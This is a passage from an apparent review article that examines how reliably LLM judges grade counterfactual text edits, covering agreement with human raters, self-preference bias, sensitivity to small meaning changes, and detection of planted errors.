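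The paper's only baseline is random guessing, at 33%. A fairer baseline would always choose the most common category for each quality. For understandability, all 30 explanations had average ratings between 3.92 and 5.58 out of 6, so always answering "high" might have done well. Fine-tuned Llama 3 70B's perfect accuracy on this quality is therefore less impressive than it looks.

On new scenarios, the same model predicted people's trust ratings correctly only 50% of the time, with or without fine-tuning. The researchers defined trust as the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, so it is the quality closest to validity. The test had only six items for trust, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that predicts ratings well can also judge whether an explanation works. Even a perfect score on trust would only show that the model could predict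 what people believed.

*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.4, without fine-tuning, and 48 people rated explanations of a computer model's predictions about one telecoms customer. The main comparison used four of the explanations, two counterfactual and two that listed how much each fact about the customer had contributed to the prediction. Each explanation was rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and the people's was 0.69.

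Much of that correlation may come from differences between the qualities. Across the study, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, their ratings will correlate with GPT-5.4's even when the two disagree about which explanation is better.

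The correlations within single qualities would settle this, but each is based on only four explanations. They range from 1.00 for transparency and simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. With four items, two rankings will match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so none of these figures is strong evidence on its own. The negative correlation is still worth following up. GPT-5.4 generally gave counterfactual explanations its highest marks for actionability, and people may have found them less helpful. In the study's sample prompt, one counterfactual raises a customer's total charges from 221.35 to 8,284.91, a change the customer could hardly act on.

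Neither study reports how well one person's ratings predict the average, so there is no human ceiling to compare the models with.

### High agreement without any bad examples

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) seems to offer clear evidence about which qualities LLM judges grade well. Twelve people with a background in software and three LLM judges marked 24 explanations of software failures as pass or fail on four criteria. Each explanation should identify what caused a failure and what change would remove it. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable on the three criteria about causes and actions but not on brevity.

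The next table shows the judges' average agreement with individual people. For comparison, it also shows the agreement of a judge that always answers "pass" and the highest agreement possible, which a judge would reach by giving each explanation the answer that most people gave it.

| Criterion | LLM judges | Always "pass" | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% | 91% |
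| Explains the causal chain clearly | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 58% | 67% |

On average, the judges agreed with people no better than if they had always given the same answer, whichever the criterion. The published rates give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at most about 0.16 for any judge on any criterion. The higher agreement on causes and actions mainly reflects how often people answered "pass".

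On the first three criteria, "always pass" is also the best possible strategy, because at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations. The sample contained no explanation that most people considered a failure, so it could not test whether the judges would recognise one. A low kappa in such a sample doesn't prove that a judge is bad. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of controlled text generation, two human annotators agreed on 98% of sentiment items, but their kappa was near zero because they gave nearly every item the same label.

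A second experiment by Porbeck and colleagues, in which LLMs tried to repair the faulty programs, provides better evidence for their judges. In one setting, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 89% of the programs whose explanations scored in the top quarter and 34% of those whose explanations scored in the bottom quarter. Easier faults probably lead to both better explanations and more repairs, so the quality of the explanations may account for only part of this gap.

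### Why the results differ

Judges come closest to people on narrow questions that a reader can answer from the text. Klein's question about food and service is one example, and the question in the label-flip study with 90 native speakers is another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, has a judge decide whether a response commits one specific violation. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between people. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. The annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's answer, which may have biased them towards it, but this would not explain why agreement on fluency was so much lower.

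SES measures only whether a premise bears one relation to an argument, yet its agreement with experts was well below the human ceiling. GPT-4 almost never accepted a wrong label on a film review, but it often did on inference, where the answer depends more on logic than on tone. A high score on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good enough for edits to arguments.

Broad or subjective qualities are hard to judge for a different reason. People disagree about them, so no judge can match everyone. In the software study, the participants did not all agree on the brevity of any explanation. Judges can still fall well short of the agreement that is possible, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for texts in Indian languages.

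A judge usually agrees more with the average or majority of several people than with a single person, because individual errors cancel out. Suppose five workers each label a text correctly 90% of the time, independently. A perfect judge would match one worker 90% of the time and the majority 99% of the time. So 90% agreement could come from a perfect judge in a study that compares it with one worker, but from a mediocre judge in a study that uses the majority.

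A person's ratings can differ from the average because of taste, not only noise. Domnich and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 70B separately on the ratings of four participants. It predicted the ratings of three with 87% to 90% accuracy, slightly better than it predicted the average, but those of the fourth with only 66%. The scenarios again appeared in the training data, and four people are too few to say which case is typical.

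How closely a judge appears to agree with people also depends on the measure. Correlation doesn't measure how lenient a judge is, so a judge that gave every edit one mark more than people did would correlate with them perfectly. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies in its own field, which mostly reported correlations and left open how closely the judgements agreed. A correlation may be enough for ranking generators, but deciding which edits to keep requires correct verdicts on the edits themselves.

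Some disagreement with people comes from the judge's own inconsistency. When Klein's judges saw accepted edits again, unchanged but in a new order, they rejected 6% to 14% of them. In *Edit Recommendation*, the judge voted three times on each item. It matched the human annotator on 95% of the items where its votes were unanimous and on two of the four where they were split. Four items are too few to show a pattern, but sending items with split votes to a person would be an easy precaution.

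Stronger judges generally do better, as the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and between Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b suggest. A current model would probably agree with the CLOMO experts more often than GPT-4 did. How much more often is unknown, because the recent studies with a human ceiling cover opinions and behaviour, not the logic of an argument.

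## Does it matter if the judge also wrote the edit?

Researchers often use the same LLM to write and grade a counterfactual edit. Huang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 for both when they compared SES with human experts. A model might score its own edits too highly for two reasons.

Shared error means the model makes the same mistake when it writes and when it judges. If it misses that rain rules out a picnic in the park, it will leave Maya's blanket on the grass and then find nothing wrong when it grades the ending. With self-preference, the edit may be good, but the model rates it higher than an equally good edit from someone else. It might recognise its own style or favour the kind of prose it tends to write.

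The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity might reduce self-preference but does nothing about a misunderstanding. A different judge helps with shared error only if it misunderstands different things. A few tests could tell the two apart:

| Test | Result under shared error | Result under self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's faulty edit with someone else's edit that has the same fault | The model approves that edit too | Approval drops |
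| Compare sound edits of equal quality | The model's own edits have no advantage | The model favours its own edits |
| Tell the model that someone else wrote its edit | The score hardly changes | The score may fall |

High marks alone don't reveal either problem, because the edits may simply be good.

### Judges related to the generator

*Truth or Twist* is the most direct study of this question for counterfactual edits. Wang and colleagues had five open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3) write edits using two prompting methods. In FIZLE, the model picks out the key words of a text and uses them to guide the edit. In FLARE, the model identifies underlying features of the text, finds the words linked to them and changes those words as little as possible. The texts were news reports, film reviews and sentence pairs from an inference task, giving 30 combinations of generator,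 method and dataset.

Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each generator. Each judge labelled the edited texts, and the researchers compared its label flip rate with the human rate, based on 45 edits per combination. The 90 human participants agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.55).

The ratio in the table is the number of combinations in which a type of judge came closest to the human flip rate, divided by the number in which it was furthest away.

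| Judge's relationship to the generator | Judges | Closest / furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, not fine-tuned on the dataset | Phi4-14B, Mistral-Large | 2.17 |
| Distilled: same size and architecture, with further training on another model's output | DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 0.83 |
| Independent, fine-tuned on the dataset | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.54 |
| Same family | Another size of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 | not stated |
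| Same model | The generator itself | not stated |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge without fine-tuning is the most reliable choice. But even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, so the researchers also recommend human oversight.

The contrast between 2.17 and 0.54 may have little to do with fine-tuning. BERT and RoBERTa are older models with 110 to 125 million parameters, while Phi4 has 14 billion and Mistral-Large 123 billion. Yet the small models were the best at labelling ordinary news reports, with F1 scores of about 95 out of 100 against about 80 for the two larger ones, so accuracy on ordinary texts seems to be a poor predictor of accuracy on edits. Using an independent judge doesn't guarantee agreement with people either, since Mistral-Large was the furthest from people for all five generators on inference edits made with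 FLARE.

The missing ratio for same-model judges can be calculated from the published differences. These judges came closest in three of the 30 combinations and were furthest away in three, a ratio of 1. They were also not consistently lenient. On average, the generators found about one percentage point fewer flips in their own edits than Phi4 did, and seven or eight points more than Mistral-Large did.

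Nearly all the judges made some of the same errors. When Llama 3 70B edited film reviews with FIZLE, people thought 42% of the labels had flipped. The model's own judgments put the figure at 86% and Phi4's put it at 85%, so replacing the generator with an outside judge would have made almost no difference here.

### Two oddities in the human comparison

The published differences between judges and people appear to be the human flip rate minus the judge's, although Wang and colleagues describe them the other way round. On the inference task, the human rate was 100%, which no judge could exceed, and all the differences are positive. A positive difference must therefore mean that the judge found fewer flips than people did. Another table in the paper confirms this. For Llama 3 8B's news edits with FIZLE, the human rate was 75.56% and the model's own rate was 60.20%, and the published difference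 is +15.36. Read this way, the judges found fewer flips than people did on inference and mostly on news, but usually more on film reviews.

The 100% is also suspicious. If the true rate were 95%, a set of 45 edits would still have a perfect result about one time in ten, but all ten combinations of generator and method had a perfect result on inference. One of the generators was Llama 3 8B, which had an F1 score of only 51 when it labelled ordinary examples from the same task. It seems unlikely that its edits always flipped the label.

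Wang and colleagues suggest that the participants relied too much on inserted keywords. When the participants' answers produced no majority, the researchers chose the label themselves. The reported numbers also seem inconsistent, because 90 people labelling 15 edits each would give only one answer for each of the 1,350 edits, but every edit supposedly had at least two annotators.

If the human rate on inference is too high, a third of the comparisons are flawed, because the judge closest to 100% is the one that reports the most flips, whether or not they are real.

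The researchers also used the judges' labels to train a BERT classifier. They report that judges that matched people better tended to supply more useful labels, but the rank correlation was only 0.41 on news and weak on the other datasets. On ordinary news reports and film reviews, the most useful labels generally came from BERT and RoBERTa, the judges that matched people worst. The researchers suspect that these labels helped because the classifier's architecture was the same as the judge's or similar to it.

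### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Most research on self-preference concerns summaries, answers and code, not edits. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early demonstration of the bias. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of other models and people. For any two of the models, the average probabilities they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1. The sum would have been 1 if both had applied the same standard, so the researchers could detect a problem without human ratings.

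GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from other summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own work. This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

A strong model's preference for its own answers may be partly justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where they could check the answers, using cases in which exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it in 86% of cases.

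Shared error could produce that 86% even without self-preference. A model that has just failed to solve a problem is less likely to recognise the solution. Comparing the judge's score with a more reliable one doesn't separate the two explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as a judge's score for its own response minus a reference judgement of that response. This corrects for real quality, but a judge that misunderstands the question will still score its wrong answer too highly.

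Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated them with a version of the replacement test. They repeated experiments from four earlier studies, looking at cases where the judge's own response was wrong or inferior. They then replaced that response with another model's wrong or inferior response to the same question. The judges voted for the replacement nearly as often as for their own response, and 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Results were similar when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which is close to an ideal test for shared error.

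No self-preference remained on the news articles from Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, so its errors may have affected this result.

Some self-preference remained elsewhere, often in larger models. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. Where self-preference disappeared, the judges were no better at judging. A judge that approves wrong answers from any model will also approve its own, so a low self-preference figure is not a reason to let a model grade its own edits.

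### Self-preference in yes/no questions

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on single yes/no criteria, the format SES uses. Software could check whether the judges' answers were right. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs and divided this by how often it wrongly passed failed outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

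With simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically significant. The effect was much larger when the judge had to decide whether a computer program would pass a given test. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares rare errors.

To check whether GPT-5's failed programs were just harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to 0 in the easiest, so difficulty explains part of the effect. Shared error could explain much of the rest. If GPT-5 misread the task when it wrote a program, it might misread it again as a judge, but it could easily spot a different mistake in another model's equally difficult program.

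The study is somewhat reassuring about the format of SES, since self-preference was much weaker when judges answered yes/no questions than when they chose between two outputs. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

The evidence on whether reasoning before the verdict helps is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using the replacement test, found inconsistent effects, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on the simple instructions.

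### Comparing responses of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference between equally good responses rather than in a judge's mistakes. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no other role in the study, scored every response from 0 to 10 on five qualities. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

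Each model then chose between its own response and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own response both times. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of responses by other models, with one response in each pair designated as the target. The bias is

β = share of pairs in which the model chose its own response both times − share of baseline pairs in which it chose the target both times

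LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference (β) of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β, −0.229, and tended to choose other models' responses. The preference was significant in 17 of the 20 models, with eight favouring their own responses and nine favouring those of others. The average β across all 20 was about 0.02, so there is little sign of a general self-preference, but individual judges can be strongly biased in either direction.

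The baseline doesn't seem to remove the effect of general preferences, for instance for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Under the paper's definition, each pair of other models' responses counts twice, once with each response as the target. A model that always prefers the longer response will choose the target in exactly half of these cases, so the baseline measures how consistently the model picks a winner rather than which qualities it prefers. If the model also writes long responses, it will choose its own more than half the time, and β will be positive even if authorship plays no part.

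The definition of equal quality is also rather narrow. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap allowed between two "equal" responses. Human experts grouped responses by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, on cases the researchers had deliberately chosen to be difficult.

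To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased models. LongCat accounted for most of the improvement, with a 69.9% reduction. The judges still recognised clearly better responses about as well as before. Judges of edits could similarly assess validity, minimality and coherence separately, but a majority vote could let an invalid edit win.

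### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Telling a judge who wrote a text can also bias its verdict. In the 2024 summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer whichever summary was labeled as their own, even when Panickssery and colleagues had swapped the labels. This happened on only one of the two news datasets, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a task that gave judges no writing style to recognise. Ten LLMs each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

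When the judges were not told which model had made a selection, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. After these changes, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

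In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and this description was true half the time. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the real author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. Six of them raised their ratings for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "other" work, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for "own" work.

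The effect was smaller and less consistent for research proposals. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility rating by about 0.1. Who actually wrote the proposal again made no significant difference.

Chae and colleagues' first experiment doesn't rule out self-preference based on style, because they removed style from the task. Counterfactual edits probably carry more style than these selections but less than ordinary prose. An edit that changes three words of a review contains very little of the generator's own writing, so a judge should find it harder to recognise than a summary or a complete rewrite.

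The prompt can still reveal the author if a model grades an edit in the same conversation in which it wrote it, since the conversation then works much like an "own" label. Mayne and colleagues start a new conversation before the model labels its edit, which would be a sensible precaution for grading too. A new conversation would hide the author, but a model that thought the park was a good place for a picnic in the rain could still approve the ending.

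## Do judges notice small changes that alter the meaning?

A good counterfactual edit can share nearly every word with the original, so a judge has to base its verdict on the few words that differ. In the bakery argument, the verdict depends on whether the edit changed "the new sign" to "the lower prices".

An edit gets the SES point only if the judge's answer about premise *p2* changes from no to yes, so it gets no point if the judge misses the change in meaning. A judge can also wrongly change its answer when only the wording has changed.

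### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both failures. Let x be a text, T(x) an edited version of it and J the judge's verdict. Invariance (S) is how often the judge keeps its verdict when a change should not matter, and sensitivity to meaning (R) is how often it changes its verdict when a change should matter:

S = P[J(T(x)) = J(x)], for edits that leave the correct verdict the same

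R = P[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], for edits that change the correct verdict

A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The size of an edit doesn't determine which formula applies, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave it just as true.

A judge with a high S can have any R. A judge that always answers yes has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that switches its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible by imagining a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and changes it with probability r after a meaningful one. No edit belongs to both groups, so s and r can be chosen independently. Averaging S and R doesn't solve this problem, because the first two judges, which are both useless, would score 0.5, the same as one that tossed a coin.

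Real judges can also trade R and S against each other. A judge that changes its verdict in response to the slightest change will have a high R and a low S. To compare judges fairly, the researchers asked them for grades instead of verdicts, applied their own cut-offs to the grades, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

### Seven ways to overstate a claim

In the experiment, seven LLM judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. One LLM edited claims that matched their evidence, and an LLM from another family checked that the facts were still the same. Three people then labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if most of the labels matched its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which people agreed too little. This left 246 edits that should change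 the verdict and 96 that should not. The judges came from different model families than the LLMs that edited and checked the claims.

The table illustrates each type of edit with an invented sentence: "In wet years, the method improved most flood forecasts for small rivers and may reduce false alarms." Scope edits widen what the claim covers, and strength edits make it more forceful or less qualified. The last column is the average across the seven judges.

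| Type of edit | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: stronger quantifier | "most" → "all" | 44.5% |
| Scope: neighbouring subject | "flood forecasts" → "flood and drought forecasts" | 44.5% |
| Strength: condition removed | "In wet years" deleted | 37.9% |
| Scope: one observation becomes a rule | "improved" → "improves" | 35.8% |
| Scope: wider population | "small rivers" → "rivers" | 29.9% |
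| Strength: intensifier added | "improved" → "substantially improved" | 23.5% |
| Strength: hedge removed | "may reduce" → "reduces" | 21.0% |
| Harmless: new word order | "in wet years" moved to the end | 8.4% |
| Harmless: more formal wording | "reduce" → "diminish" | 5.3% |
| Harmless: formatting | "flood forecasts" in bold | 2.9% |

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges rarely reacted to harmless edits but also missed about two thirds of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. It gave the same text the same grade only 41% of the time, but its verdict stayed the same after 92% of the harmless edits, so random variation can't account for most of its sensitivity to meaningful ones.

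All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits than to strength edits, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. However, the judges noticed missing conditions, a type of strength edit, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. They most often missed changes to hedges and intensifiers. Such words can decide whether a counterfactual edit succeeds. In the CLOMO argument about petrol prices, for example, the human expert only weakened "is responsible for" to "partly leads to".

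The judges were mostly small or cheap models, so stronger ones may well do better. They were also compared at different values of S, from 0.906 to 0.979. GLM-4.7 Flash, for example, had only two usable cut-offs, and a stricter cut-off lowers R. A judge may also have noticed a change but not lowered its grade enough to cross the cut-off. The paper's abstract claims that prompts asking for accuracy affect scope and strength in opposite ways, but the paper lists this as not measured.

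### Two similar texts, one verdict

A related failure occurs with medical notes. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, with a medical error in only one note of each pair. Fifteen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters read each note separately and decided whether it contained an error.

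The researchers counted how often a model judged both notes in a pair correctly. Tossing a coin for each note would achieve this 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. Models tend to give two almost identical notes the same verdict, which means one verdict has to be wrong, whereas coin tosses give the notes different verdicts half the time.

The usual measures don't show this. If half the notes contain errors, a model that reports an error in every note has an F1 of 0.67, which looks moderate, but it never judges both notes in a pair correctly. In most cases where a model flagged both notes, it had quoted the faulty sentence as evidence in the faulty note, so it could find the relevant sentence but couldn't tell which version was correct.

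*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library from the RAND Corporation that tests judges for both kinds of failure. An LLM rewrote responses so that the correct verdict was reversed. On average, four judges including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the new correct verdict 50.0% of the time on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, and 63.3% of the time on HarmBench, which covers harmful content.

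These figures are very rough, since the FORTRESS test used only ten responses and the judges' results ranged from 30% to 70%. Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. But on HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict on exact duplicates only 68% of the time, so much of the apparent effect of layout (50% to 62%) could be ordinary error or inconsistency.

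A judge can also ignore a change in the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, distinct from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper) kept medical conversations the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty. Still, a judge cannot measure an edit's validity if it gives the same verdict whether the intended label is positive or negative.

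### Predicting human votes without understanding the text

Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the standard comparisons are too easy, which may explain why judges often agree well with people despite missing so much. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a dataset's labels favoured, using only surface features: answer length, counts of things like punctuation and digits, and short strings of characters. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot answers, the programs correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes, where chance is 50%. On three other sets of paired answers, the figure was between 55% and 62%.

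A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes has therefore not shown that it understood the answers. The researchers propose subtracting the surface-only result from the agreement between people:

validation power = agreement between people − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

If people agreed with each other on 80% of pairs, only the 13 points between 67% and 80% would be left to show that a judge could do more than react to appearances.

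This doesn't prove that judges rely on surface features, or that the human votes are bad. Thorough answers are often longer, so length can correlate with quality. The programs also had an advantage over most judges because they were trained on votes from the same dataset. In the two cases where the researchers could test a program on a different dataset, kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11. Short strings of characters can also include whole words, so the programs had some information about content.

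Small edits are a harder test because they remove most of the clues, such as length and layout, that a judge could otherwise use to choose between two texts. Two reviews that differ by three words are nearly identical in both. High agreement with human preference on ordinary chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will notice a successful edit.

### The same alteration in different places

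Even when a small change affects a judge's score, the size of the effect can depend on the surrounding text. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence from a Wikipedia article by adding "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" and "or". They placed up to nine sentences on each side of it. Seven LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were given the original and altered documents together and scored their similarity in meaning from 0 to 100.

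All seven judges penalised negation most and swapping "and" and "or" least, but their scores differed widely. When comparing a single sentence with its negation, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 each gave the lowest average score, 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the highest, 52. When the negated sentence was part of a document of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, compared with 16% for GPT-4o.

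Two documents that differ by one sentence are similar, so a high score here is correct. But similarity, like word overlap, doesn't measure validity.

GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, when the alteration came in the first half of the document, while position changed the other models' scores by about one point at most. Researchers can swap two answers to correct for the order in which a judge sees them, but they can't correct for this effect the same way because the position of a change is part of the edit. A judge with this bias could score a generator that tends to rewrite openings differently from one that rewrites endings, even if their edits are equally good.

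Context had a more consistent effect. When the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article, scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences give the alteration something to contradict. For example, a claim that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with a description of O'Hare as a major hub, but has little to do with an article about the film *Goodfellas*.

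The prompt also changed the results. When the researchers removed the descriptions of what each range of scores meant, Gemma's average score for negated sentences rose from 81 to 91, and its position effect for negation fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. In another version, Gemma turned each document into a list of facts, and a program calculated how many facts the two lists shared. Identical documents scored only 58 on average in this version, because Gemma listed different facts each time.

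### Faults planted in research papers

Finding a small fault is harder when the judge has a whole research paper to read and doesn't know what to look for. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested LLM systems that write peer reviews. They used an LLM to plant logical faults in 133 papers on AI and language processing. In one paper, the LLM changed a result in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. In another, it changed a claim that a method beat certain earlier methods to a claim that the method "outperforms all existing models". For comparison, they also made harmless changes to spelling, grammar and layout.

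They then compared the reviews of the original and edited papers by the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive remarks and the overall score. The faults had no significantly greater effect than the harmless changes for any system on any measure. To check that the method could detect a difference, the researchers added a comment about the fault to existing reviews and lowered the score. The difference was then significant on all three measures.

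The comparison could still miss a reviewer that mentioned some faults without becoming more negative overall. *ProReviewer* (2026) checked whether reviews of 115 of these papers explicitly mentioned the faults, and the best automatic reviewer found only 27% of them.

Newer models do better on other planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from small slips to blatant contradictions, in 30 recent papers. The table shows the share of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a review and then with detailed instructions.

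| Model | Short request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Detection generally improved as the errors became more blatant. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of the errors in machine-learning papers. These were errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, so the higher figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal, but not how the same models would do on the logical faults of 2025. Nobody seems to have measured S and R for the strongest current models, and an R of 0.319 is probably too pessimistic for them.

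Models still miss some changes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as removing a statement that the paper had reported every measure. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that commented on everything could also score well.

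### Does it help to show the judge both versions?

A judge that sees only the edited text can't know that a sentence is missing, so it seems sensible to show it the original too. Direct comparison can help with ordinary answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with only 3.9% when it saw both answers together. In pairs where one answer was better but the separate scores tied, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% when the difference was small and 94.1% when it was large.

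Counterfactual edits are often among the harder cases to judge. Forcing a judge to pick a winner can also create a difference where there is none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers they had scored almost equally, and the winner often changed when they judged the pair again. The judge should therefore be able to answer that nothing important has changed.

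Deletions are hard for models to notice even when both texts are available. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models saw an original document and a shortened copy and had to list what was missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that these models were very good at finding added text, but that their F1 scores were 56.9% lower on average for deleted text.

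Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in judges that compared a medical note with a transcript of the consultation. When an error added or altered something, the judges scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the question and taking votes did not solve the problem. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The best version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

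Edits are easier to judge than medical notes because an ordinary program can compare the two versions and list every added, deleted or replaced word. The judge then only has to decide whether those words matter, though it may still decide wrongly. While preparing their experiment, Chen and colleagues showed an LLM both versions of each claim and asked whether the second had a broader scope. The LLM detected only 24.1% of the scope edits and 8.8% of the strength edits.

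People had not confirmed all of these edits. The wording of the question also probably explains part of the second figure, since deleting "may" makes a claim more certain but doesn't obviously broaden its scope. In an earlier trial, though, the model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time identifying the change but judging that it didn't matter.

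## Which other biases of LLM graders affect edit scores?

An LLM judge that overlooks an important change may still be influenced by factors unrelated to an edit's quality, such as the order of two texts in the prompt. The table shows where four such biases can arise.

| | Labelling an edit | Yes/no questions about one edit (SES) | Rating one edit | Choosing between two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
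| Order of the texts | no | no | only if the judge also sees the original | yes |
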